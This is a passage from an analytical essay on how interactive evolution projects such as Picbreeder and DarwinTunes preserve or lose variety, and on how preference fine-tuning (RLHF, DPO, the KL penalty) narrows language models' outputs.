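This remedy narrows the possibilities before the user makes any choice. A user can't evolve a hat with a generator trained only on shoes, and a style of shoe missing from the training pictures will probably be hard to reach. Over long sessions, repeated mixing and mutation also produce lists of input numbers unlike those the generator was trained on. Bontrager and colleagues think this is why the pictures develop more visual flaws the longer people evolve them.

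The interface also affected how widely people searched. Volunteers asked for ways to save their best pictures and generate a new random batch. Without a way to save, they explored more conservatively because a risky choice could permanently lose a good picture. A save button might therefore increase variety as well as comfort. The older website Picbreeder had already gone further by letting users start new lines of evolution from saved results.

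### Merging many people's votes

If one person gets tired after 20 generations, many people could share the work. The Living Image Project ran on the web from September 2006 to November 2007, showing visitors a population of colour pictures and letting them vote for their favourites. The program bred a new generation after every 300 votes. According to Secretan and colleagues, the project collected 8,346 votes but completed only 25 generations.

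That is about 17 days per generation and 20 votes a day. Each visitor could cast up to 25 votes a day, so one person voting daily could have cast them all. This produced hardly more evolution than a single user manages in one long session.

Secretan and colleagues also argue that the voters worked against each other. A picture becomes recognisable only if people keep selecting for the same thing, and visitors who voted separately couldn't agree on whether a blob should become a face or a fish. Averaging their votes can produce a picture that pleases none of them. This is plausible, but the Living Image record can't confirm it, because a compelling landscape took one user 40 generations, so 25 might have been too few even if everyone had agreed. Secretan and colleagues were also explaining why their own website, Picbreeder, lets each user follow a separate path.

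DarwinTunes, a music experiment, merged people's ratings and still ran for 2,513 generations. Imperial College London's *On the origin of music by means of natural selection* describes a population of 100 eight-second loops of sound, which listeners rated in batches of 20 on a five-point scale. The program then paired up the ten best loops in the batch and mixed their musical elements to make 20 new ones, which replaced the batch. Each generation required ratings for only 20 loops, while Living Image had to wait for 300 votes. *Evolution of Music by Public Choice* (MacCallum, Mauch and colleagues, 2012) reports 6,931 raters, or about seven new loops per person, so hardly anyone needed to get tired.

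To test whether the loops had improved, the researchers later had people rate loops from different generations side by side. Scientific American's *How Listeners Shape the Evolution of Music* reports that average appeal rose rapidly for about 600 generations and then levelled off. Chord clarity and rhythmic complexity, which were both associated with higher ratings, levelled off at around the same time.

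The obvious explanation is that the loops had become as good as they could get, or too similar for listeners to have a real choice. MacCallum and colleagues tested for other causes with the Price equation, which splits the change in a population's average into two parts. Write *z* for a loop's appeal, *w* for its number of offspring, and Δ*z* for how much the offspring's average appeal differs from the parent's. Then

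$$\Delta\bar{z} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w,z)}{\bar{w}} + \frac{\mathrm{E}(w\,\Delta z)}{\bar{w}}$$

The first term measures selection and is positive when appealing loops have more offspring. The second measures transmission and is negative when offspring are less appealing than their parents. Suppose the average loop scores 3.0 and the loops that become parents average 3.4. If their offspring average 3.0, the population makes no progress even though listeners are still choosing the more appealing loops.

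MacCallum and colleagues attribute most of the plateau to loops being passed on less faithfully over time. Mixing two good loops may break up elements that only worked together, and a random change may easily spoil a pleasing loop. They estimate that the loops had not reached peak appeal, so a plateau in ratings is not evidence that a population has run out of variety. In the theorem by Ferbach and colleagues, improvement stops only when outputs no longer differ in value, but the theorem assumes perfect copying, and copying in DarwinTunes was poor.

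The program's design may also have set a limit. Sharon Levy, who teaches music literature at the Juilliard School, told Inside Science that such a program can evolve only so far, partly because it works with very short segments. Armand Leroi, one of the researchers, thought the loops sounded like electronic dance music partly because of the sort of people who would visit the site. Merged ratings reflect the taste of the people who take part, which may differ from the general public's.

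Claidière, Kirby and Sperber (2012), in *Effect of psychological bias separates cultural from biological evolution*, object that DarwinTunes leaves out much of how real music changes, because its mutations are random, while human musicians alter what they pass on in ways that reflect their own biases. They point to experiments in which artificial languages, passed from one learner to the next, acquired properties of real languages without anyone selecting the better versions. So the process that produces variations can move a population towards familiar forms even if the choosers have no preference. Since the mutations in DarwinTunes are random, it is reasonable to attribute its pleasant chords to the listeners' choices. A trained generator has biases of its own, so the chooser may be less responsible for the results.

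The *μTunes* experiment also bred melodies by popular vote and examined more closely how they changed. The melodies became less complex and more consonant, while their rhythms became more varied. There was also rudimentary evidence that the population was splitting into genres, which suggests that merged votes don't always push a whole population towards a single compromise.

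## How did interactive evolution preserve variety?

Picbreeder, which opened in August 2007, divided the work of evolving pictures among many people without merging their choices, and kept every picture they published.

### How Picbreeder worked

Secretan and colleagues describe a session with five steps:

1. Start: the user begins with random pictures or continues from a published one.
2. Choose: the screen shows 15 pictures, and the user selects between 1 and 14 of them.
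3. Breed: the program mutates the selected pictures, mixing them if there are several, and shows the next 15.
4. Repeat: the user keeps choosing for as long as they like, and can go back a generation or ask for different offspring.
5. Publish: the user puts one picture on the site, with tags such as "face" or "fish".

Any other user can then branch from the published picture, which means starting a new line of evolution from it while keeping the original.

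Each picture comes from a small neural network that takes a pixel's coordinates and its distance from the centre and returns the pixel's colour. Mutation can change the strength of a connection or add neurons and connections, so pictures can become more complex over generations.

Within a Picbreeder session, the population narrows as in any other interactive evolution, but newly published pictures join the archive without replacing old ones. If the next hundred users all branch from stormy lighthouses, storms will make up a larger share of the archive, but anyone can still continue a sunny lighthouse from the first week. A style can become rare, but it can't disappear as it does when a generator learns only from the latest picks.

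People also have to be able to find the rare pictures. Picbreeder's front page showed the top-rated and most-branched pictures, which favours whatever is already popular, but it also showed eight random pictures each time it loaded. Users could also search by tag or follow a picture's family tree to its parents and children.

### What branching added

By August 2010, the site held more than 7,500 published pictures. The average one took about 20 generations in its own session, but 151 counting all its ancestors. About 88% of the pictures were branches of earlier ones, so people usually started from better material and didn't work unusually hard. Half the sessions lasted 11 generations or fewer. Branching from a landscape that already had a shoreline and a skyline produced a different one in 14 generations, while another landscape had taken 40 from a random start.

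Secretan and colleagues also looked at the 763 "top-rated" pictures, which had at least three ratings and an average of 3.0 or more. About 98% had taken more than 20 generations in total, the usual limit for a single user. They conclude that few of these pictures would have come from someone working alone.

That is probably right, but it doesn't show that people prefer pictures with longer histories. Nearly all pictures on the site had long histories, and top-rated ones averaged 154 cumulative generations, compared with 151 for all pictures. The correlation between a picture's generations and its rating was only 0.09. There was also no version of Picbreeder without branching to compare it with.

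The parents of the top-rated pictures are better evidence for keeping everything. The 763 top-rated pictures had an average of 0.37 top-rated children each, so about 280 of them had a top-rated parent. The other 63% or so had parents outside the top-rated group or came from a random start. If the site had kept only its top-rated pictures, it would have cut off most of the lines that led to later favourites. Many of the lower-rated parents may have been overlooked rather than disliked, since a picture needed three ratings to qualify and the average picture received only 1.4.

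Top-rated pictures had about four times as many top-rated children as the average picture, but about four times as many users also branched from them (1.09 against 0.27). So they may have produced more favourites because more people tried, rather than because they were better starting points.

Ten users, about 2% of those registered, published over half of the top-rated pictures, and one user published more than 2,500 pictures, about a third of the archive. The site had received 85,000 visits, but most visitors only looked at pictures, so the archive's variety reflects the tastes of a few enthusiasts more than those of visitors in general. Secretan and colleagues show pictures of a wide range of subjects, including faces, animals and planets, but they didn't measure diversity.

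### Aiming for a picture that people had already found

Woolley and Stanley (2011), in *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, tested whether Picbreeder's algorithm could find some of the site's pictures again when given them as targets. They chose six pictures and replaced the human user with a formula that scored each candidate by how closely its pixels, and the differences between neighbouring pixels, matched the target. They used a population of 150 instead of 15 and ran the search 20 times for each target, for up to 30,000 generations per run.

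| Target | Generations on Picbreeder | Successful runs out of 20 | Average generations in successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple pattern | 1 | 14 | 3,774 |
| Crescent | 12 | 11 | 3,500 |
| Eye | 12 | 1 | 4,840 |
| Warp | 5 | 0 | – |
| Butterfly | 90 | 0 | – |
| Skull | 74 | 0 | – |

The line that led to the skull on Picbreeder went through about 1,100 pictures (74 generations of 15), while a failed run went through about 4.5 million.

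Woolley and Stanley explain the failures with what they call stepping stones, the intermediate pictures on the way to a discovery. The skull's ancestors included pictures resembling a crescent, a doughnut and a dish. Users kept each one because they liked it, without looking for a skull. A search that rewards similarity to a skull gives a doughnut a low score and discards it. In the only run that found the eye, the intermediate pictures looked like an eye, and the run took 400 times as many generations as the original.

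One objection is that matching pixels is nothing like human preference. Someone looking for a skull would be pleased to see one slightly to the left of the target, while a pixel formula might penalise it heavily. Woolley and Stanley reply that a better measure of similarity would make the results worse, because it would rate a doughnut as even less like a skull. They also checked that the formula could guide an easier search. When they supplied the right network structure for the simple pattern and let evolution adjust only the connection strengths, 19 of 20 runs succeeded.

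This is a good answer to anyone proposing a better formula, but it doesn't apply to a person who has a goal. Such a person might see promise in a symmetrical blob with two dark spots long before it resembles a skull. The experiment introduced a goal and removed human judgment at the same time, so we can't tell how much each change mattered. Woolley and Stanley say that re-evolving the skull from scratch would be virtually impossible even for a human, but they don't report testing this.

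The comparison also relies on hindsight. The skull is one of thousands of pictures that users happened to find, and if they had found a good octopus instead, that could have been the target. Hitting one particular picture is much harder than finding any picture that people like. A second Picbreeder, with new users and no goal, probably wouldn't produce the same skull either. Woolley and Stanley accept that the skull appeared only once, but they argue that people should judge such a system by its steady supply of interesting pictures rather than its ability to repeat one.

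### Other methods reached the targets

Later work showed that a search with a target can succeed. Gaier, Asteroth and Mouret (2019) returned to the problem of recreating pictures that users had evolved. They found that quality diversity methods, which keep good candidates of many different kinds, did far better than a search that rewards only closeness to the target. This supports the stepping-stone argument, because a method that keeps varied candidates can keep a picture of a doughnut even when the target is a skull.

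Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, reproduced the skull exactly with gradient descent, the standard way of training neural networks. Gradient descent repeatedly makes small adjustments to all the connection strengths at once to reduce the remaining error. The 2011 failures therefore came from combining a target with that particular evolutionary search, not from the target alone.

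But the two skull networks work very differently inside. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2026) reports that changing a single connection strength in the Picbreeder network can open the skull's mouth or make it wink. Similar changes to the trained network distort the picture more chaotically. Kumar and colleagues describe the trained network as fractured, because it handles one idea in several disconnected pieces, and entangled, because features that should be independent affect each other.

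This matters for variety because the next menu consists of mutations of the current picture. Mutating the Picbreeder skull could offer a user several expressions to choose from, while mutating the trained one would mostly offer damaged skulls, even though the two pictures are identical. It isn't clear that the lack of a goal caused this difference, because evolution also built its network up gradually from a simple one, while gradient descent trained a network with a fixed structure. Kumar and colleagues suspect that large AI models have similar problems, but their experiments used networks that each draw a single picture.

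### Rewarding difference

If stepping stones don't resemble the goal, a search could stop rewarding resemblance. Novelty search, which Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley developed, rewards candidates for differing from those already found. Woolley and Stanley (2014), in *A Novel Human-Computer Collaboration*, give its measure of novelty, called sparseness:

$$\rho(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\mathrm{dist}(x,\mu_i)$$

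Here *x* is a candidate, μ₁ to μₖ are its *k* nearest neighbours among the candidates found so far, and dist measures how different two candidates are. Sparseness is the average distance from *x* to those neighbours. Suppose *k* is 3 and the candidates are robots in a maze, compared by where they stop. A robot that stops 2, 3 and 4 units from its nearest neighbours has a sparseness of 3. One that stops in an empty part of the maze, 20, 22 and 24 units from its neighbours, has a sparseness of 22 and is much more likely to become a parent.

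The program also saves sufficiently novel candidates in a permanent archive and includes them in later comparisons. Without the archive, the search could alternate between two areas, because each would count as novel again once the search had left it.

The distance measure determines what counts as new. Two pictures of a lighthouse in a storm could differ in almost every pixel, so a search that measured distance by pixels could keep producing storms forever and count each one as novel. If distance were measured by weather instead, the search would soon have to produce other conditions, such as fog.

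Searching for novelty can help even when there is a goal, such as reaching the end of a maze. The "hard" maze in the 2014 study has dead ends that are close to the goal but walled off from it. A search that rewarded closeness to the goal solved this maze in only 4 of 30 runs, because robots in the dead ends scored well and any route out first led away from the goal. Novelty search tested about 33,000 robots on average before finding a solution. Once robots had filled the dead ends, stopping there was no longer new, so the search favored robots that ended up elsewhere.

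Novelty search has a weakness, which is that most new things aren't interesting. In a large enough space, it can keep finding new kinds of useless behaviour indefinitely. A person can recognise what is worth pursuing but gets tired, so it makes sense to combine novelty search with human choice.

### A button for something different

*Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (2012) proposed this combination, and the 2014 study tested it in the mazes. Users saw the paths of 12 robots, selected promising ones and pressed one of three buttons. "Step" bred one new generation, as in ordinary interactive evolution. "Novelty" ran novelty search in the background, starting from the selected robots, until it found 12 that were new compared with everything seen so far in the session. "Optimize" ran an ordinary search for the goal, which is useful once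 a robot is close to reaching it.

On the hard maze, users with a Novelty button needed 32 operations on average, and 59% of those operations were uses of the button. A second group without the button needed about 1,180. On an easier maze, the averages were 30 with the button and 149 without it.

The average of 1,180 exaggerates the typical benefit. The standard deviation was about 1,840, so a few extremely long runs must have raised the average. A Novelty operation also tests many robots that users never see. The average number of robots tested, including unseen ones, was about 7,500 with the button and 24,400 without it, a threefold difference instead of a 37-fold one. The groups also had different people, and the Step button made smaller changes to connection strengths in the group that had Novelty, which may explain some of the difference.

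The Novelty group had only six users, all familiar with novelty search and evolutionary algorithms. They could see the whole maze and knew where the robot had to go. Woolley and Stanley argue that seeing the route isn't enough, since the other group could see it too. A search that rewarded robots for progress along the correct route also needed about 27,000 robots. So the study gives fairly good evidence that a supply of different options helps informed users get past dead ends. It didn't test whether the button would help someone exploring pictures without a goal, or whether the results would be more varied.

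### Different by whose measure?

Kowaliw, Dorin and McCormack (2011), in *Promoting Creative Design in Interactive Evolutionary Computation*, did test ways of adding variety to open-ended picture-making. Visitors to a website and a gallery evolved abstract images by picking one of 16 at a time. In each generation, the program used one of three methods to produce one of the 16:

- Random: it generated a completely new image.
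- Distance: it made 160 mutants and chose the one most different from a memory of 12,000 images, based on three statistics of colour and brightness.
- Creativity: it chose a candidate whose own offspring tended to fall in a region of those statistics that the remembered images didn't reach.

Each visitor used one method for the whole session, and 96 gave usable answers to a survey afterwards. On a scale from 1 (novel) to 5 (repetitive), they rated the images they had been offered at 2.42 with the creativity method, 2.72 with the random one and 3.43 with the distance one. The distance method directly maximised a measure of difference, yet people found its images the most repetitive. Kowaliw and colleagues think this happened because the method kept pushing the population away from what the user had selected.

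The creativity method clearly beat the distance method on this question (*p* < 0.01), but its advantage over random images could easily be chance (*p* = 0.41). It did somewhat better on how creative the offered images seemed, at 2.23 against 2.77 (*p* = 0.08), but with 18 comparisons in total, we would expect a few results like that by chance.

It is also unclear how the method could have had much effect, because users hardly ever picked the image it added. An unpicked image could still contribute, because the program's settings gave each image about a one-in-five chance of being bred with the user's favourite when it was replaced. But the median visitor stayed for only 9.5 generations, which left little time for these contributions to build up. The negative result for distance seems more useful than the positive one for creativity, because it shows that a program can maximise a plausible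 diversity score and still produce images that bore people.

### Keeping the best of each kind

Quality diversity methods protect variety by limiting which candidates compete. The best-known one, MAP-Elites, sorts candidates into a grid by type and keeps the best one found for each cell. A new candidate can replace only the one in its own cell. In a grid of lighthouses sorted by weather, a new stormy lighthouse could replace a worse stormy one but never a foggy one, however much people preferred storms.

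*Controllable Exploration of a Design Space via Interactive Quality Diversity* (Sfikas, Liapis and Yannakakis, 2023) added user choice to this method to design apartment layouts. The program sorted layouts into a grid of 4,096 cells by how compact the rooms were and how close the corners were to right angles. It showed the user four layouts from a small window on the grid. After each pick, it centred the window on the chosen layout and bred thousands of new ones from parents inside the window. Layouts outside the window stayed in the grid.

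The researchers tested this with 12 simulated users, who each picked layouts by a fixed formula. After ten picks, the layouts in the grid fitted the user's taste better on average than those from MAP-Elites without a user. But they filled fewer cells for all 12 users, so steering still reduced variety.

Keeping old layouts doesn't immediately solve the problem of changing tastes. When one simulated user wanted compact rooms for five picks and then the opposite, the fit dropped sharply. The program needed about five more picks to get close to the unguided method, because the window had to travel back across the grid. With enough further picks, it did better. A real person might not be that patient, and might have tastes unrelated to compactness or right angles. *Quality Diversity through Human Feedback* addresses the problem of unrelated tastes by learning the measures of difference from people's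 judgments of what is interestingly different.

### Replacing the people with models

Picbreeder ran only once, so it is hard to say which features made its archive varied. Earle and colleagues rebuilt it, replacing the users with vision-language models, which take both images and text as input. In most experiments the model was Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. In each session, the model received 100 pictures from the shared archive, branched from one or started afresh, chose among 15 pictures in each of 20 generations, and then published one. Each experiment ran for 2,000 sessions and was repeated six times.

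Visual coverage is measured by turning each picture into an embedding and choosing 100 pictures spread as widely as possible. The score is the smallest radius at which spheres around those 100 include every other picture, so a larger score means a wider range. Semantic coverage applies the same calculation to model-written captions of the pictures.

| Chooser | Visual coverage | Semantic coverage |
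|---|---|---|
| People on Picbreeder | 0.681 | 0.730 |
| Random choices | 0.612 | 0.692 |
| One model | 0.614 | 0.696 |
| One model with 1,000 personas | 0.665 | 0.734 |

A single model scored no higher on coverage than random choice. Its pictures were more recognisable, nearly matching the human archive on a score for how well the pictures depict 1,824 everyday objects. But its archives were likely to contain dozens of trivial variations on the same form, such as a fox or a fishbone. This repetition barely affects the coverage scores, which depend on the range of pictures in an archive.

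The comparison with people isn't entirely fair. The researchers instructed the model to evolve images resembling familiar objects, a goal that Picbreeder never set for its users. They also had to fix the length of each session, because the models tended to publish quickly and stop. Newer models don't necessarily choose better. Gemini 3 Pro scored worse than Gemini 2.5 Pro and kept returning to mushrooms.

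When the program replaced a quarter of the model's selections with random actions, visual coverage rose to 0.638 and semantic coverage to 0.717, with no loss of recognisable objects. When it replaced all of them, so that the model only chose where to branch and rated the results, coverage fell back to about the level of random choice. Random picks can make a small population lose styles, but this archive keeps every published picture, so they can move the model away from its usual choices without erasing anything.

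Memory had a less regular effect. A model given only the current screen often published duplicates, and its visual coverage was 0.527. Adding the previous step raised coverage to 0.614, but with ten previous steps it fell to 0.512, and the archives filled up with near-photographic views of soda can tops. *The AI Picbreeder Experiment*, the project's website, shows one such run's top-rated pictures, all of them can tops with a perfect score of 5. The raters were copies of the same model, so their approval isn't independent evidence that the can tops were good. With the full session in memory, coverage recovered to 0.595, but those models also had an extra instruction to explain how their picture differed from others, which may account for the improvement.

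The model also kept branching from the same pictures. Earle and colleagues measured how balanced each archive's family tree was. The score was 0.235 for one model, 0.363 for people and 0.540 for random choice. Even when all selections within sessions were random, the model's choice of where to branch kept the score down to 0.275. Keeping every picture, as Picbreeder did, therefore lets people return to neglected styles, but someone has to want to do so. On the original site, people with different interests did this. One prolific user concentrated on plain geometric shapes, while others preferred insects or faces.

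Earle and colleagues tried to imitate these differences by giving the model personas, short descriptions such as a love of fractals or a habit of restarting from scratch. Ten personas didn't increase visual coverage. Some kept to their own small areas of the archive, and one that was searching for the red of terracotta clay published many almost identical red squares. With 1,000 personas, visual coverage rose to 0.665, close to the human figure. The researchers suggest that each persona rarely saw its own earlier work among the 100 pictures offered, so it had to start from something made to a different taste.

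The 1,000 personas scored slightly higher than people on semantic coverage, but that result is doubtful. Between 10% and 20% of their pictures were dense, noisy patterns that people can't interpret. The other experiments produced almost none. A captioning model may describe such a pattern as almost anything, making similar pictures seem to have very different meanings. These patterns make up 200 to 400 pictures in an archive of 2,000, which could be enough to raise a score based on only 100 reference points. Earle and colleagues propose captioning each picture several times to see whether the descriptions agree.

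## How far does preference fine-tuning narrow a model's outputs?

Picbreeder's archive can add pictures of storms and keep everything else, but a generative model can only make storms more likely by making other outputs less likely, because its probabilities for each prompt add up to 1. How much less likely those other outputs become in preference fine-tuning depends heavily on one number in the training formula.

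### What the training aims for

RLHF and DPO usually aim for a high average reward, minus a charge for moving away from the starting model. Write π₀ for the starting model's probabilities, π for the new model's, and *r* for the reward. Training looks for the π that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

KL stands for Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(*y*)/π₀(*y*)) over the new model's outputs. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities to outputs, and β sets how heavily the formula penalizes divergence.

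At the best π, shifting a little probability from one output to another can't improve the total. This is only true when *r*(*y*) − β log(π(*y*)/π₀(*y*)) is the same for every output, and rearranging gives

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Each output's new probability is its old probability multiplied by exp(reward/β), rescaled so that the probabilities of all outputs sum to 1.

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, work out what this means for two outputs. If people pick the storm over the sun with probability *p*, the Bradley-Terry model sets the reward gap at log(*p*/(1 − *p*)). A model that starts with equal shares of both then ends up with

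$$\frac{\pi(\text{storm})}{\pi(\text{sun})} = \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

A 60/40 preference means odds of 1.5. At β = 1 the model's odds are also 1.5, so its outputs split 60/40, as people's choices do. At β = 0.1 the odds are 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, so 98% of its lighthouses are stormy.

| How people choose (storm/sun) | Storms at β = 1 | Storms at β = 0.1 | Storms at β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
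| 51/49 | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 60/40 | 60% | 98% | practically 100% |
| 80/20 | 80% | 99.9999% | practically 100% |

According to Slocum and colleagues, developers typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1, so the last two columns are the realistic ones. The numbers are for rewards on the Bradley-Terry scale. A developer who doubles all the rewards would have to double β to get the same result.

The formula also explains why Ferbach and colleagues could equate many rounds of retraining on winners with a single run of RLHF. Multiplying by $e^{r}$ *n* times is the same as multiplying once by $e^{nr}$. So if the rewards stay the same and each round starts from the previous round's model, *n* rounds at β = 1 produce the same model as one round at β = 1/*n*. For example, one ordinary run at β = 0.1 is equivalent to ten rounds at β = 1.

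This equivalence does not hold if every round penalizes distance from the original model instead of the latest one. With the same rewards, each round then has the same optimum, so further rounds add nothing.

The formula describes the optimum that training moves toward, but real training may stop well short of it because developers run a limited number of steps and a neural network only approximates the optimum. Still, Slocum and colleagues saw signs of narrowing when they trained a 7-billion-parameter model with DPO. When asked for two-sentence stories about a doctor and a relative, the model kept reusing the same name for the doctor and the same family relationship.

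### Reward, penalty or both

Slocum and colleagues blame the KL penalty for the lost diversity. That sounds backwards, since the penalty pulls the model towards its more varied starting point. Without it, the best strategy would be to produce only the highest-scoring output. Their argument is that the penalty does two jobs at once:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) = -H(\pi) + H(\pi,\pi_0)$$

Here *H*(π) is the entropy of the new model's outputs, so the first term favours variety. The second term, cross-entropy, favours outputs that are likely under the starting model. Developers make β small so that the rewards can change the model's behaviour, but this also weakens the incentive for variety. Slocum and colleagues propose giving the two terms separate weights.

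Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, blame the pursuit of average reward itself and say that a KL penalty merely opposes it. They analyse a simplified learner that has a probability *p* for each possible outcome and gradually adjusts these probabilities. Write *a* for an outcome's advantage, meaning its reward minus the current average reward. For any two outcomes *i* and *j*,

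$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j} = p_i a_i - p_j a_j$$

Suppose a model makes 50% storms, 30% snow scenes and 20% garbled pictures. Storms and snow get a reward of 1, and garbled pictures get 0. The average reward is 0.8, so storms and snow have the same advantage of 0.2. But training pushes the model toward storms by 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 and toward snow by only 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06, because the model already makes more storms. Storms' lead over snow grows even though nobody prefers storms to snow.

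Sinha and colleagues conclude that collapse is unavoidable even when rewards are equal, which seems too strong. If all three kinds of picture were equally good, every advantage would be zero and the model would not change. In the example, the push also fades as the garbled pictures disappear. With a KL penalty, the optimum keeps storms and snow at their original ratio of five to three.

The two diagnoses are more similar than they look, because in both a strong reward outweighs a weak pull towards variety. It is reasonable to blame the setting of β as much as either term.

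Sampling adds a further bias toward common outputs. *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (Gai, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) studies reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. Training can reward a correct solution only if the model produces it. If a model uses a valid approach once in 1,000 attempts and training samples 100, the approach has only about a 10% chance of appearing, while common approaches nearly always appear and get reinforced. The paper's proof concerns right and wrong answers, but RLHF also learns from samples of the model's own outputs, so it probably tends to miss rare styles too.

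### A liking for typical text

People's choices may themselves favour whatever the model already does most. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that annotators, the people who judge the outputs, tend to like text that is familiar and easy to process. They call this typicality bias and write the reward, leaving out noise, as

$$r(y) = r_{\text{true}}(y) + \alpha \log \pi_0(y)$$

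The first term is how useful the response really is, and α is the strength of the bias. Putting this reward into the optimum gives

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\; e^{r_{\text{true}}(y)/\beta}$$

Suppose storms and suns are equally good, and the starting model draws storms 60% of the time and suns 40%. An unbiased reward keeps that split. With α and β both at 0.1, the exponent is 2 and the share of storms rises to 69%. Lowering β to 0.01 raises the exponent to 11 and the share of storms to 99%. The bias works as a tiebreaker, so it matters most for requests such as jokes and stories, where many answers are about equally good.

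To estimate α, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated responses for correctness and overall helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings. Within these pairs, people tended to give higher helpfulness ratings to the response to which a base model, one without fine-tuning, assigned a higher probability. The estimate of α was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, each ±0.07.

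This is good evidence that ratings correlate with typicality, but weaker evidence that typicality explains mode collapse. Two equally correct responses can differ in clarity or completeness, and raters may prefer likely text because it is clearer. The estimate also uses likelihood per token, whereas the formula uses the likelihood of the whole response. For a 100-token response, the α of 0.57 must therefore be divided by 100, giving 0.0057. At β = 0.1, the exponent is then about 1.06 instead of 6.7, which would sharpen the distribution only slightly. At β = 0.01, it would be 1.57.

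When a model does the choosing, it could acquire a similar bias from its own training. In *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) tested this on two families of open models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, by having the model from each stage of training judge pairs of short stories. When the judges were asked which story was better, training didn't increase any judge's preference for the more predictable story by even one percentage point, although with only ten prompts, the researchers can't rule out an increase of about five points. Training did make the judges more sensitive to a story's length and to the order of presentation. When asked which text was more creative, one judge chose a scrambled version of a story over the original 87% of the time.

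### One reward for people who disagree

Pooled choices between pairs look the same whether everyone slightly prefers storms or, as in the earlier example, 60% of people insist on storms and 40% on suns. A reward model therefore learns the same small gap in reward in both cases. At β = 0.1, the fine-tuned model draws a sun 2% of the time, even though 40% of people insist on one. A generator that learned directly from the same two groups' choices on very large menus produced a 60/40 mix.

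Whether amplifying the majority's choice is a fault depends on why raters disagree. Slocum and colleagues note that raters disagree 37% of the time in HH-RLHF, their training dataset, and that researchers think much of this is random error. If so, the amplification cleans up the data, as a vote would, but if raters disagree because their tastes differ, it removes what the minority likes.

Disagreement seems to be common on open-ended requests. In *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025), 25 people compared each of 500 pairs of responses to such requests. They often disagreed about which response was better, and on some pairs they split almost evenly. Reward models and model judges matched the human ratings less well on the pairs people disagreed about. Each person judged a pair only once, so we don't know whether they would choose the same way again, or how much of the disagreement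 was stable taste.

### Losses before the preference stage

Before collecting preferences, developers usually train a model to imitate example answers, a step called supervised fine-tuning. If the model becomes narrower during this step, people's choices between its outputs can't have caused it.

Researchers once tended to blame preference fine-tuning for narrowing a model's outputs. A well-known study by Kirk and colleagues (2023) found that RLHF made summaries less varied, both for a single input and across inputs. But the same study found no meaningful difference in diversity for instruction following, as Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) point out in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*. The models Kirk and colleagues tested are also several generations old now.

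*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) traces losses of diversity stage by stage in Olmo 3, a family of open 7-billion-parameter models with a public checkpoint after each stage. The researchers generated 16 responses per prompt on 15 tasks and measured the average embedding distance between responses. The Think version reasons in writing before it answers, while the Instruct version answers directly. The table shows each stage's effect as a percentage of the base model's diversity. The last row uses embedding distances that Zhang and colleagues measured for poems by Tulu 3, another open model.

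| Model | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Final reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 Think | −62% | −4% | +4% |
| Olmo 3 Instruct | −38% | −23% | −5% |
| Tulu 3 70B (poems) | −54% | −22% | – |

In all three rows, the supervised stage removed more variety than DPO. The two Olmo versions kept similar shares of the base model's diversity, 38% and 34%, but lost the rest at different stages. Karouzos and colleagues attribute this difference to the training data. Think was trained on answers from only two models, which left little variety for DPO to remove. Instruct was trained on a wider mix of sources. Its supervised stage started from the already narrowed Think model and recovered a median of 40% of the lost diversity, so supervised training can also increase a model's diversity if the examples are varied enough.

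Olmo's results are weak evidence about human taste. Its developers built the preference pairs with a method called Delta Learning and, for Instruct, added pairs judged by a GPT model, so the DPO column shows the effect of training on pairs like these. The supervised examples also came from models, including DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4, which had gone through their own post-training. Some of the diversity Olmo appears to lose in supervised fine-tuning may therefore be narrowing inherited from those models.

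Other studies conflict on which stage matters most. Nik Khah and Bahreini measured how predictable each stage's stories were to an outside model. Supervised fine-tuning made Zephyr's stories 25% less surprising per token, and DPO left the figure at 24%. For OLMo-2, the figures were 9% and 7%. These results also point to the supervised stage, though predictable stories aren't necessarily similar to each other. But *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) describes a study in which supervised fine-tuning preserved diversity and DPO reduced it. After alignment, 40% to 79% of the questions in a factual benchmark produced answers that all had the same meaning.

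Stories from language models often feature a lighthouse and a character called Elias. The same paper reports that Hamilton and Mimno traced this pattern to 3,053 stories in the post-training data of one open model. This supports the view that the contents of the training data can matter as much as the training method.

Some of the drop in diversity is harmless because it comes from the model making fewer mistakes. Karouzos and colleagues estimate that narrowing among correct answers accounted for only 38% of the drop on a set of simple programming tasks, but 83% on a test of following precise instructions.

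The trade-off is harder in creative writing, which has no wrong answers to remove. The effective number of different stories among 16 fell from 6.9 to about 2.6, even though the wording of Think's stories became more varied, with measured variety rising from 0.23 to 0.80. A model judge still preferred the fine-tuned models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. Versions of Olmo that skipped both supervised fine-tuning and DPO kept nearly all their variety in this task, but their stories won only about half the time.

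### How similar are current models' answers?

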